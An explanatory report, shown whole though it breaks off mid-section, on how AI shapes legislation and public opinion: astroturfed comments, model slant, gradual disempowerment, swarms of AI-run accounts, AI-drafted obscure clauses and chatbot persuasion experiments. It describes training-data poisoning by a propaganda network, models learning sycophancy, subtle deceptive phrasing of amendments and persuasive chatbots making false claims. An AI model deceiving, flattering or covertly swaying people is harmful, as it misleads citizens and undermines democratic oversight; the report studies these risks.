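# Early Detection of AI Influence on Legislation and Public Opinion, and How Institutions Can Respond

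## What AI influence on a democracy is, and why it is hard to see early

AI influence on a democracy is a change in what citizens believe or officials decide that would not have happened without an AI system's output, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on huge collections of text to write and converse, and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Legislators draft with LLMs, and lobby groups use them to send comments to regulators. LLMs also answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

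AI influence is defined by its effects, so it can occur without AI text, and vice versa. If a member of parliament has a chatbot polish a speech but says what she would have said anyway, the speech is AI text without AI influence. A voter who picks up an argument from a chatbot and repeats it to friends in his own words has passed on AI influence, but there is no AI text to find. Detecting machine-written text is therefore only part of detecting AI influence.

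### Deliberate use, slant and drift

In the most familiar case, a person, company or government deliberately uses AI to push a position it already holds. In January 2024, phone calls in a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary and "save their vote" for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) gives an estimate of 25,000 people reached.

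AI influence can also arise without anyone running a campaign. A model may have a political slant, meaning that its answers systematically favour some parties, people or policies, and users who assume the answers are neutral absorb the slant without noticing. The developer may have introduced the slant on purpose or may not know about it.

Drift is harder to picture because each step is harmless. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an agency that reliably checks the identity of everyone who comments on its proposals. Its officials have long taken a well-argued letter as a sign that the sender knows and cares about the subject. Once most people write with AI help, officials can no longer infer this from good prose, and they misjudge the public even though every letter is genuine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also expect public debate to narrow when staffers, journalists and campaigners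 all ask a few similar models to frame an issue for them. They support this with experiments, including some showing that ideas in model output are less varied. Nobody has yet traced such narrowing in a real political debate to its source, so drift has the weakest evidence of the three cases.

AI companies' own lobbying and campaign spending is a different subject, because an oil company could spend money in the same way and the spending would work much the same way if LLMs could not write. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI super PACs (campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and OpenAI's president is one of its main donors. Its rival, Public First,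 has backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI also declared $5.79 million of federal lobbying for July to September, according to the filings in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

It also leaves records. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal filings to calculate, before election day, that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. No comparable filing exists for a slant or a drift. The two subjects would overlap if an AI company tuned the model that legislators use to write AI law. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, calls that a serious concern in an interview for McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, but the article reports no case of it.

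### Where AI output enters

A bill usually begins as a rough text from a legislator's staff, a government department or an outside group. Lawyers who work for the legislature put it into legal form, a committee hears witnesses and amends it, and the full chamber votes. Outside text comes in at the start, as research or ready-made clauses, and again in committee, where lobbyists offer members amendments. Senior staff and then the members themselves vet early drafts, so there are many chances to remove a bad clause. Priestley worried that a lobbyist could bypass this review by taking AI-written language to a committee chair, and that it could pass without a lawyer ever reading it, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

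Agency rules follow another route. The legislature gives an agency the power to fill in details. The agency then publishes a proposal, invites comments during a formal public consultation, considers them, and issues the final rule. A policy scholar notes in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that US law requires agencies to consider the comments, and that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency skipped required steps. An agency that receives a large volume of machine-written comments therefore cannot simply discard them. Some governments now also use AI to read the comments. British officials used an in-house tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes, which took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. If the sorting favored one side and the checkers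 missed it, that would also be AI influence.

AI output reaches these processes, and the public opinion behind them, at four points.

Priestley used LLMs to research how other states protect the data they hold. She found a Californian law this way, contacted a digital rights group about it, and then introduced a bill modelled on it. If she would not have found the law otherwise, this is AI influence, though not a sinister kind. She talks openly about using LLMs, but Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) suggests that other politicians do not always do so.

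**Submissions to officials.** In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against two clean-air rules. A consultant with ties to the gas industry ran the campaign behind them through CiviClick, an AI-powered platform for generating comments. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied had not sent a comment. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), describes the campaign and calls for prosecutors to investigate it. Such campaigns are usually called astroturfing, which means organised support or opposition disguised as the spontaneous view of many independent citizens.

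A voter might ask a chatbot what a ballot measure would do and vote based on the answer. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated opinions. The collections are not a representative sample of users, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

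**Social media.** For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such post, a question about a baseball player's statistics.

### How a model comes to have a slant

A model's slant can come from its training data, from later training on preferred answers, or from its operator's instructions. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection, and in doing so picks up regularities in what people write. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models. Only about 5% of the documents in the initial training collections had a political leaning. Across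 all the datasets, including those for later training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29, depending on the dataset. On eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated very strongly with those in the data (0.88), but eight issues are few and a correlation does not establish the cause.

Governments can also affect this stage by controlling what text is available. State media supplies up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

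Next the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant. It trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, then has people rank several answers to the same question and adjusts the model towards the kind they rank highly. Whoever writes the guidelines for those rankings has to judge which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, so models trained this way learn to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

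Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that one sort of slant originates in this later training. They asked seven small open models, before and after it, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China beforehand and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from their developer's home country. But with only seven models that pattern could be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that most policy stances were already present before the later training began. The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because Bladon and Bent studied rivalries between states, while Ceron and colleagues studied matters like welfare and migration. Bladon and Bent also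 concede that their multiple-choice test may miss leanings in models before the later training. Both stages probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the topic.

The last step is the operator's instructions. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, and users normally do not see it. Filters can also block a question or alter an answer. This is the quickest way to introduce a slant. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed the Grok episode on an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 that same morning. People noticed because the result was absurd. A prompt that tilted only the answers about, say, a pension reform would not have drawn such attention. Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given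 behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process.

### Why the early signs are faint

Political persuasion of any kind tends to have small effects per person, and polls have trouble detecting small effects. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. If chatbots moved a hypothetical 4% of that group from one side of a referendum to the other, support would change by 0.13 × 4, or about half a percentage point, which can decide a close vote. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. To detect the change reliably, a pollster would need two random samples of roughly 145,000 people each, and would still not know that chatbots were the reason for it.

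Conversations with chatbots are also private. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can read the same page and object, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that chatbot users have no such common forum. Answers also vary with wording, so two neighbours who ask the same chatbot the same question in different terms can get answers that favour opposite sides. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced one side's contested terms with the other's while keeping the question the same. The answers changed sides in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones.

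Machine-written text looks like any other competent text. Detectors become less accurate when someone paraphrases or lightly edits the output, and a strict setting will wrongly flag text written by real citizens. In a survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), only 8% were very confident that they could tell real from fake content online.

The hardest obstacle is that nobody can observe the same country without AI. Even the Los Angeles case, which is about as well documented as such cases get, doesn't settle whether the comments changed the vote. The board rejected the clean-air rules after the comments arrived, and the opinion article infers that the flood "seemingly worked". But the gas industry was fighting the rules anyway, and the regulator had already weakened them, so the board might have voted the same way without the comments. The case offers good evidence of deception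 but much weaker evidence of influence in the strict sense.

The usefulness of a sign of influence depends on when it appears. Lead time is the interval between the first reliable sign and the decision the influence could affect, and it is negative when the sign comes after the decision. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation in February 2026, months after the comments and too late to affect the vote. A late sign can still be useful if it comes before entrenchment, the point at which an influence has become hard to reverse because laws, habits or dependence have formed around it. The Los Angeles board could reconsider its rules, but it would need a new proposal, a new consultation and another vote. Dependence is harder to undo. Glenn Youngkin, as governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use one company's AI to find regulations to cut. Once staff have organised their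 work around such a tool, the supplier gains leverage over them. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about that leverage, as well as outages and sudden changes to the model.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

AI influence on a democracy is illegitimate when someone hides who is speaking or that a system favours a side, impersonates real people, or misrepresents how many people hold a view. Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and using AI does not in itself make it wrong. By this standard, a citizen can openly sign a letter that a chatbot wrote, but a letter sent under a stolen name is illegitimate even if it is handwritten. Impersonation occurred in Los Angeles, where residents' names appeared under comments they never sent. As an example of false numbers, IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that 90,835 of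 118,756 responses to a British consultation on tobacco and vaping came from machines, and that officials noticed in time to exclude them.

There is a serious case against drawing the line any tighter. Dealing with the state takes reading and writing, and organised, well-funded groups have always been better at both. Zu argues that LLMs make it easier to understand a ruling, draft a complaint or translate an official notice, and some of those requests would otherwise have achieved nothing. Priestley makes a similar point about legislators, who have no paid staff in Vermont and many other states. A blanket rule against AI-written submissions would silence many of these people, while a determined campaigner would get around it by paraphrasing. Strict identity checks also put off some genuine respondents. How much participation AI will add is less certain. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence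 Project, 48.7% of people said one of the main reasons they stayed out of community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing, and help with writing does not change that belief.

The standard fits deliberate use best. It also covers a slant that the developer or operator knows about and does not disclose, but it barely applies to one that nobody has discovered. It does not apply to drift at all, because nobody has lied, so the case for acting against drift has to rest on its effects on public debate.

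## Theories of how AI influence grows unnoticed and becomes hard to reverse

Nobody has followed AI influence on a democracy from its beginnings to entrenchment, so accounts of how it could get that far are still theories. They are useful for detection because each implies an early, observable change. Three describe how the influence could grow: institutions stop needing the public, fake crowds mislead the public, or lobbyists mass-produce obscure legal clauses. An older theory about technology in general explains why governments might respond to any of these too late.

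### Institutions that no longer need the public

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work that people used to do. It can happen without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep institutions serving them. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions also cannot function without their labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that for states this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

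They argue that most governments rely heavily on revenue from their citizens, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. If AI systems come to do much of the work, more of the revenue will come from AI profits, and a government will lose less by neglecting its citizens. Governments also need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders and come from the population they would have to suppress. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that check, and software that predicts unrest could let a government stop a protest before it starts. In this scenario, politicians also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until citizens cannot follow the law without AI help. Elections still take place and oversight boards still meet, but officials risk less by ignoring voters, so votes influence them less.

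Going back would be difficult because a state that kept human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind rivals that replaced theirs with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) adds that as an agency automates its tasks, it loses the staff who knew how to do them, and with them the ability to correct or replace the system. Even the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would make citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

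The doubtful step in the argument is that governments that need people less will also listen to them less. The main evidence for it comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI early, but wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Both monarchies have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose political voice than that their welfare would fall. Even the evidence on political voice is mixed, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may help rulers avoid democracy without undermining a democracy that already works.

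Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments court them because they vote. One could answer that pensioners vote in a state that still runs on human officials, soldiers and judges. That seems fair, but then the argument works only once automation reaches the state's own staff as well as the wider labour market.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early signs in the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in law, policy and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Complexity is a poor sign because it rises for other reasons. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites a study of US laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, before LLMs existed, in which major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar ones passed under unified government. Counting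 AI tools in government measures exposure to AI, which may or may not lead to people losing influence. The most direct sign is whether policy still changes when public opinion does, but measuring that takes years of polls and votes. The share of public revenue that comes from wages should fall sooner, though by itself this would show only that a government has less reason to listen to the public.

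### Crowds that do not exist

Public opinion could also shift because people misjudge what everyone else thinks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
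- They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's replies.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly posted the same material repeatedly on a schedule. This was easy to spot and often achieved little. For example, the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People are more inclined to believe a claim they have encountered before, but *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites experiments in which this effect disappeared when people distrusted the source.

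Agreement among strangers is more persuasive than repetition by one person because it looks like new evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten strangers has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 1.5 to 1. If all ten endorse it independently, the odds rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, but if one stranger posts the same endorsement ten times, they stay at 1.5 to 1. Ten accounts in a swarm run by one operator deserve no more weight than that one stranger, and none if the operator would push the claim whether or not it was true. A reader who mistakes them for ten people will still be tempted to count their posts as ten independent judgments.

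Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm of AI-run accounts could plant one message in communities that normally disagree, worded to suit each, so that it seems to have support from all sides. Likes from the same accounts would add to this impression and could lead the platform to show the posts to more people. Real users would then repeat the message, making part of the consensus genuine.

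Repeating claims across many websites can also influence AI models. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently to get them into the data used to train models. If this works, chatbots may repeat the network's claims to people who have never seen its sites.

How much a swarm would change minds on a real platform is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues list documented cases of deepfakes, fabricated news outlets and the Pravda network, but none fully meets their definition of a swarm. They present the harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also expect some people to protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or relying on verified news outlets. Simon and Altay's point about trust also applies, since people may give little weight to a crowd of unknown accounts. Lasting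 identities are an attempt to get around this, because a local group becomes somewhat familiar with an account that has chatted there about football for a year.

A swarm should produce accounts that differ in style and history but take up the same argument at nearly the same time. Monitoring software can look for such coordination without judging whether the argument is true. But real movements also post in bursts, and an operator can train a swarm to imitate them. Comparing online opinion with a representative poll would help, because a manufactured consensus should appear online before public opinion shifts, if it shifts at all. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a target of harassment may have left public life by the time monitors have distinguished an AI campaign from ordinary criticism.

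### Clauses that nobody notices

A lobbyist can get a sentence into a bill without persuading the public. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways a reader would not expect. In 2009, a US Senate committee considered 564 amendments to the health care bill that became the Affordable Care Act. McKay studied these amendments and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and a group's donations to senators on the committee made its amendments more likely to pass.

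The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, both affiliated with Harvard, argue that AI will make such clauses cheap to produce. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) describes a system with three parts. An LLM trained on past amendments drafts many small changes to a bill and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one does. An economic model calculates which changes would earn the client most. A model of the legislature, built from past votes, donations and alliances, suggests whom to approach and how. Teams of well-paid lobbyists can take days or weeks to prepare and compare alternative clauses for one client. With such a system, one firm could do this for every state legislature at once, including small ones where campaigns are cheap and a single donor has a lot of influence.

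Obscurity makes a clause hard to remove as well as hard to spot. A 2013 Massachusetts bill would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data, and privacy advocates liked it. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. If it had become law, anyone trying to repeal it would have had to argue against protecting children.

Sanders and Schneier concede that AI cannot supply access to legislators or money for campaigns. This may be the theory's biggest weakness, given what McKay found about donations. If lobbyists already have more good clauses than legislators willing to sponsor them, easier drafting will not change much. Opponents can also use the same tools to find hidden provisions in bills. In their 2025 article, Sanders and Schneier judge that the risks of AI-written law are "not dramatically different" from those of today.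 But they also cite research finding that, in American state legislatures, the members with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists. Easier drafting probably matters most for these members, since they have little time to check what they receive.

Research on LLMs as lobbyists has advanced since January 2023, when John Nay, a researcher in law and AI, published an early test. The model read a summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its own business, then judged whether the bill might be relevant to the company. One OpenAI model did worse than a simple benchmark, but its successor did better. Nay expected firms to use less and less human oversight as models improved. Later that year, *LegalBench* (2023) included the task in a standard set of legal tests for LLMs. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) studied how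 a model might phrase amendments strategically, using 4,439 pairs of bills and companies, compared with 500 in Nay's data.

Commercial products now cover part of the chain. According to McQue, FiscalNote, which says it has clients in all three branches of the US federal government, sells a tool that helps draft legislation and forecasts which bills will pass. The essay *Can we rely on law* cites recent research in which leading models were exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes, and warns that legal remedies for loopholes are slow. The first two parts of the chain therefore no longer look speculative, though none of this proves that anyone has run the whole system for a client.

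A rise in narrow amendments with one clear beneficiary would be a sign of AI influence, particularly if several legislatures receive clauses that differ in wording but have the same effect. Researchers have traced lobbyists' model bills with software that matches copied text, but it would miss these clauses. A reviewer would have to work out who gains from each one. Donation records could help, but North Dakota, for example, requires lobbying reports only once a year, so the evidence will often arrive after the vote. Sanders and Schneier therefore want shorter bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and a rule that lobbyists publish their requests within days of making them.

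### Acting before the evidence is good

Each of these signs is weakest at the start, when a response would be easiest. The British scholar David Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) favored decisions that would do limited harm if they turned out to be wrong, and did not think better prediction would solve the problem.

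*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge considered a good early decision about a technology. Such a decision keeps other options open and has a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. People also find any error quickly and lose little by it. Someone has to keep monitoring the technology after it has become established. A parliament following this advice might let its staff draft with LLMs but record which passages an LLM wrote, avoid long contracts with a single supplier, and make sure that some drafters still work without the tool.

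Weak evidence can justify record-keeping even when it cannot justify a ban. Suppose such safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent damage that would cost 50 units to repair after entrenchment. They are worth having if the chance of that damage is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A ban that prevented the same damage but gave up 25 units of benefit would need a chance above 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real ones, but a ban would need the higher chance as long as it cost more than the safeguards.

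The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of regulation, most of it environmental, and finds many successes. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emitted a known pollutant. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where fairly few operators, all competent, could build in several layers of protection. They struggled when the harm depended on how people and politicians reacted, when its cause was newly discovered, or when the technology was diffuse and hard to define. Much AI influence fits that description. But some of it takes familiar forms, such as comments submitted under stolen names or undisclosed lobbying, and governments can act on those without waiting for new knowledge.

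Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real power. This gap in his advice matters for democracies because a technology that affects how laws are made affects the whole electorate.

If the dilemma holds, an AI tool should become harder to give up before anyone knows how it affects decisions. An institution can measure that difficulty fairly easily, for instance by switching the tool off for a week and seeing which work stops.

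### Why sceptics expect less

Sceptics doubt that much of this will happen. Simon and Altay base their case on decades of research in which political persuasion usually failed. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections, and nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

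Simon and Altay think the obstacles that produced these results remain even with AI. Attention is scarce, so a thousand more messages mostly compete with each other. People who read false stories tend to seek them out, and they can already find plenty online. Making a fake more realistic adds little when an old photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and that trust is hard to create with AI.

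The 2024 elections seemed to bear this out. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Sanders and Schneier agree, at least about misinformation, arguing in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* that the feared "death of truth" did not come.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it will change society about as slowly as electricity or the internet did, however fast the models improve. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises their three stages. Invention produces a better model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and in diffusion, the slowest stage, people and organisations adopt it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformative effects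 to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. So far there is little sign of the mass displacement of workers that gradual disempowerment requires. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with the pair about AI's dangers, accepts that growth has been ordinary, that US unemployment is below 5%, and that even some jobs that looked vulnerable have gained workers and pay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that acting too early can do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

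### What the sceptics' evidence leaves open

The research on advertising is strong, but it concerns messages that voters did not ask for, whereas chatbot users request the answers they get, so attention is less of an obstacle. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with LLMs have significantly changed opinions on conspiracy theories, vaccination and climate, though in experiments with paid participants. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, but that figure is dated. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find or create election information, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

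AI influence should be weakest in national elections, because voters hear from so many sides. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where few messages circulate. Few circulate about a committee amendment or a consultation on boiler standards. Experiments on voters don't test whether a tired legislator will notice a clause in a bill.

The evidence that AI had little effect on elections in 2024 is thin. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* calls the alarm before that year's US vote premature, but also says researchers still know little about AI's effects. Ordinary polls miss small shifts in opinion, so the lack of a visible effect rules out only a large one.

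Slow diffusion protects against some dangers more than others. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of a swarm's operator or a lobbyist with a drafting tool. A state that replaces its officials and soldiers does have to go through that process, so their argument is a good reason to expect gradual disempowerment to be slow, but a weaker reason to expect it not to happen. *AI is not normal technology* accepts their points about slow diffusion and the gap between capability and reliability, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has.

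Adaptation is not automatic either. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that the US federal government is bad at the ordinary policymaking it requires. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience should cover diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones, because nobody can foresee AI's social effects. This is close to Collingridge's position, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Sceptics who favour resilience have little reason to oppose cheap monitoring, though they have good reason to ask what finding would disprove each theory.

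| Theory | Predicted early sign | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Policy follows public opinion less closely as the state relies less on taxes from wages and on human staff | Heavily automated states stay as responsive as similar states that automate little |
| Manufactured consensus | Accounts with different styles and histories take up one argument together while representative polls stay flat | People who meet a swarm do not change their views or their idea of what others think |
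| Cheap targeted lawmaking | More amendments with a single beneficiary, worded differently but with the same effect in several legislatures | Such amendments do not increase where lobbyists use AI heavily |
| Collingridge dilemma | The cost of giving up an AI tool rises before anyone knows how it affects decisions | Institutions replace tools they have used for years quickly and cheaply |

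## Experiments on whether AI changes citizens' political views

The sceptics rely mainly on research into political advertising, but since 2025 several teams have tested chatbots directly. They ask people for their view on an issue, then randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for one side. The rest have a neutral conversation or none. The researchers then ask everyone for their view again. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups afterwards must come from the conversation. On a small scale, this solves the problem that nobody can observe the same country without AI.

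An experiment of this kind can give early warning by showing, months before a vote, what a system is able to do. But it cannot show whether anyone is using the system that way, or how people behave outside a paid study.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel et al., 2025) reports three earlier experiments, with 4,829 participants in total, in which messages written by LLMs shifted readers' attitudes even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Later and much larger experiments support the finding on tailoring but not the one on interaction.

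### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest of these experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average across setups, participants moved 9.4 points further than the control group. In a direct comparison, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

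The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and information about the user, and estimated the effect of each separately.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power used in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Persuasion training | A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
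| Prompting | Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | The model or its training draws on the user's own views and, in some versions, personal details | 0.4 points |

A model's size mattered less than what its developers did after the initial training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released nearly eight months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

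For the persuasion training, the researchers first used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a model to predict how far a given reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely increased persuasion. The small model's result is a problem for early detection of influence campaigns, because models of that size can run on a laptop, where no AI company sees the conversations.

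Psychological techniques did surprisingly poorly. A bare instruction to be persuasive worked better than recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values or using deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out the other person's own experiences. Persuasion was correlated with the number of checkable claims, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points.

Across all conversations, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got only 62% right when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of claims made in those settings were inaccurate. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political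 Persuasion* that he suspects a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A high error rate might therefore be a sign that someone has tuned a model to persuade, but a low rate wouldn't rule this out, because an accurate model can be persuasive too.

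An independent study by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, casts doubt on how general the finding about facts is. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in the United States and seven models, on a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so their numbers are not directly comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. They reused the British researchers' instruction to rely on facts and found that it did not make the models more persuasive overall. The instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

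GPT-5 was most persuasive when left to choose its own approach, and it then often urged people to act, for example by calling a representative. Views shifted more in conversations with such appeals, while citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger shifts. This correlation does not show that the appeals caused the shifts, since a model may make them after the user shows signs of being persuaded.

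In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, at 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 reached 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 reached 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 reached 11.8. The margins of error on these overall figures are wide, but a Claude model had also come first in August, and Grok was usually last. Persuasiveness differed between models and between two versions of GPT-4o, so a test of one release is a poor guide to the next. An authority that relied on such tests would have to repeat them with every major update.

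### Voters before real elections

The experiments closest to an actual campaign took place before three national elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and to stick to facts.

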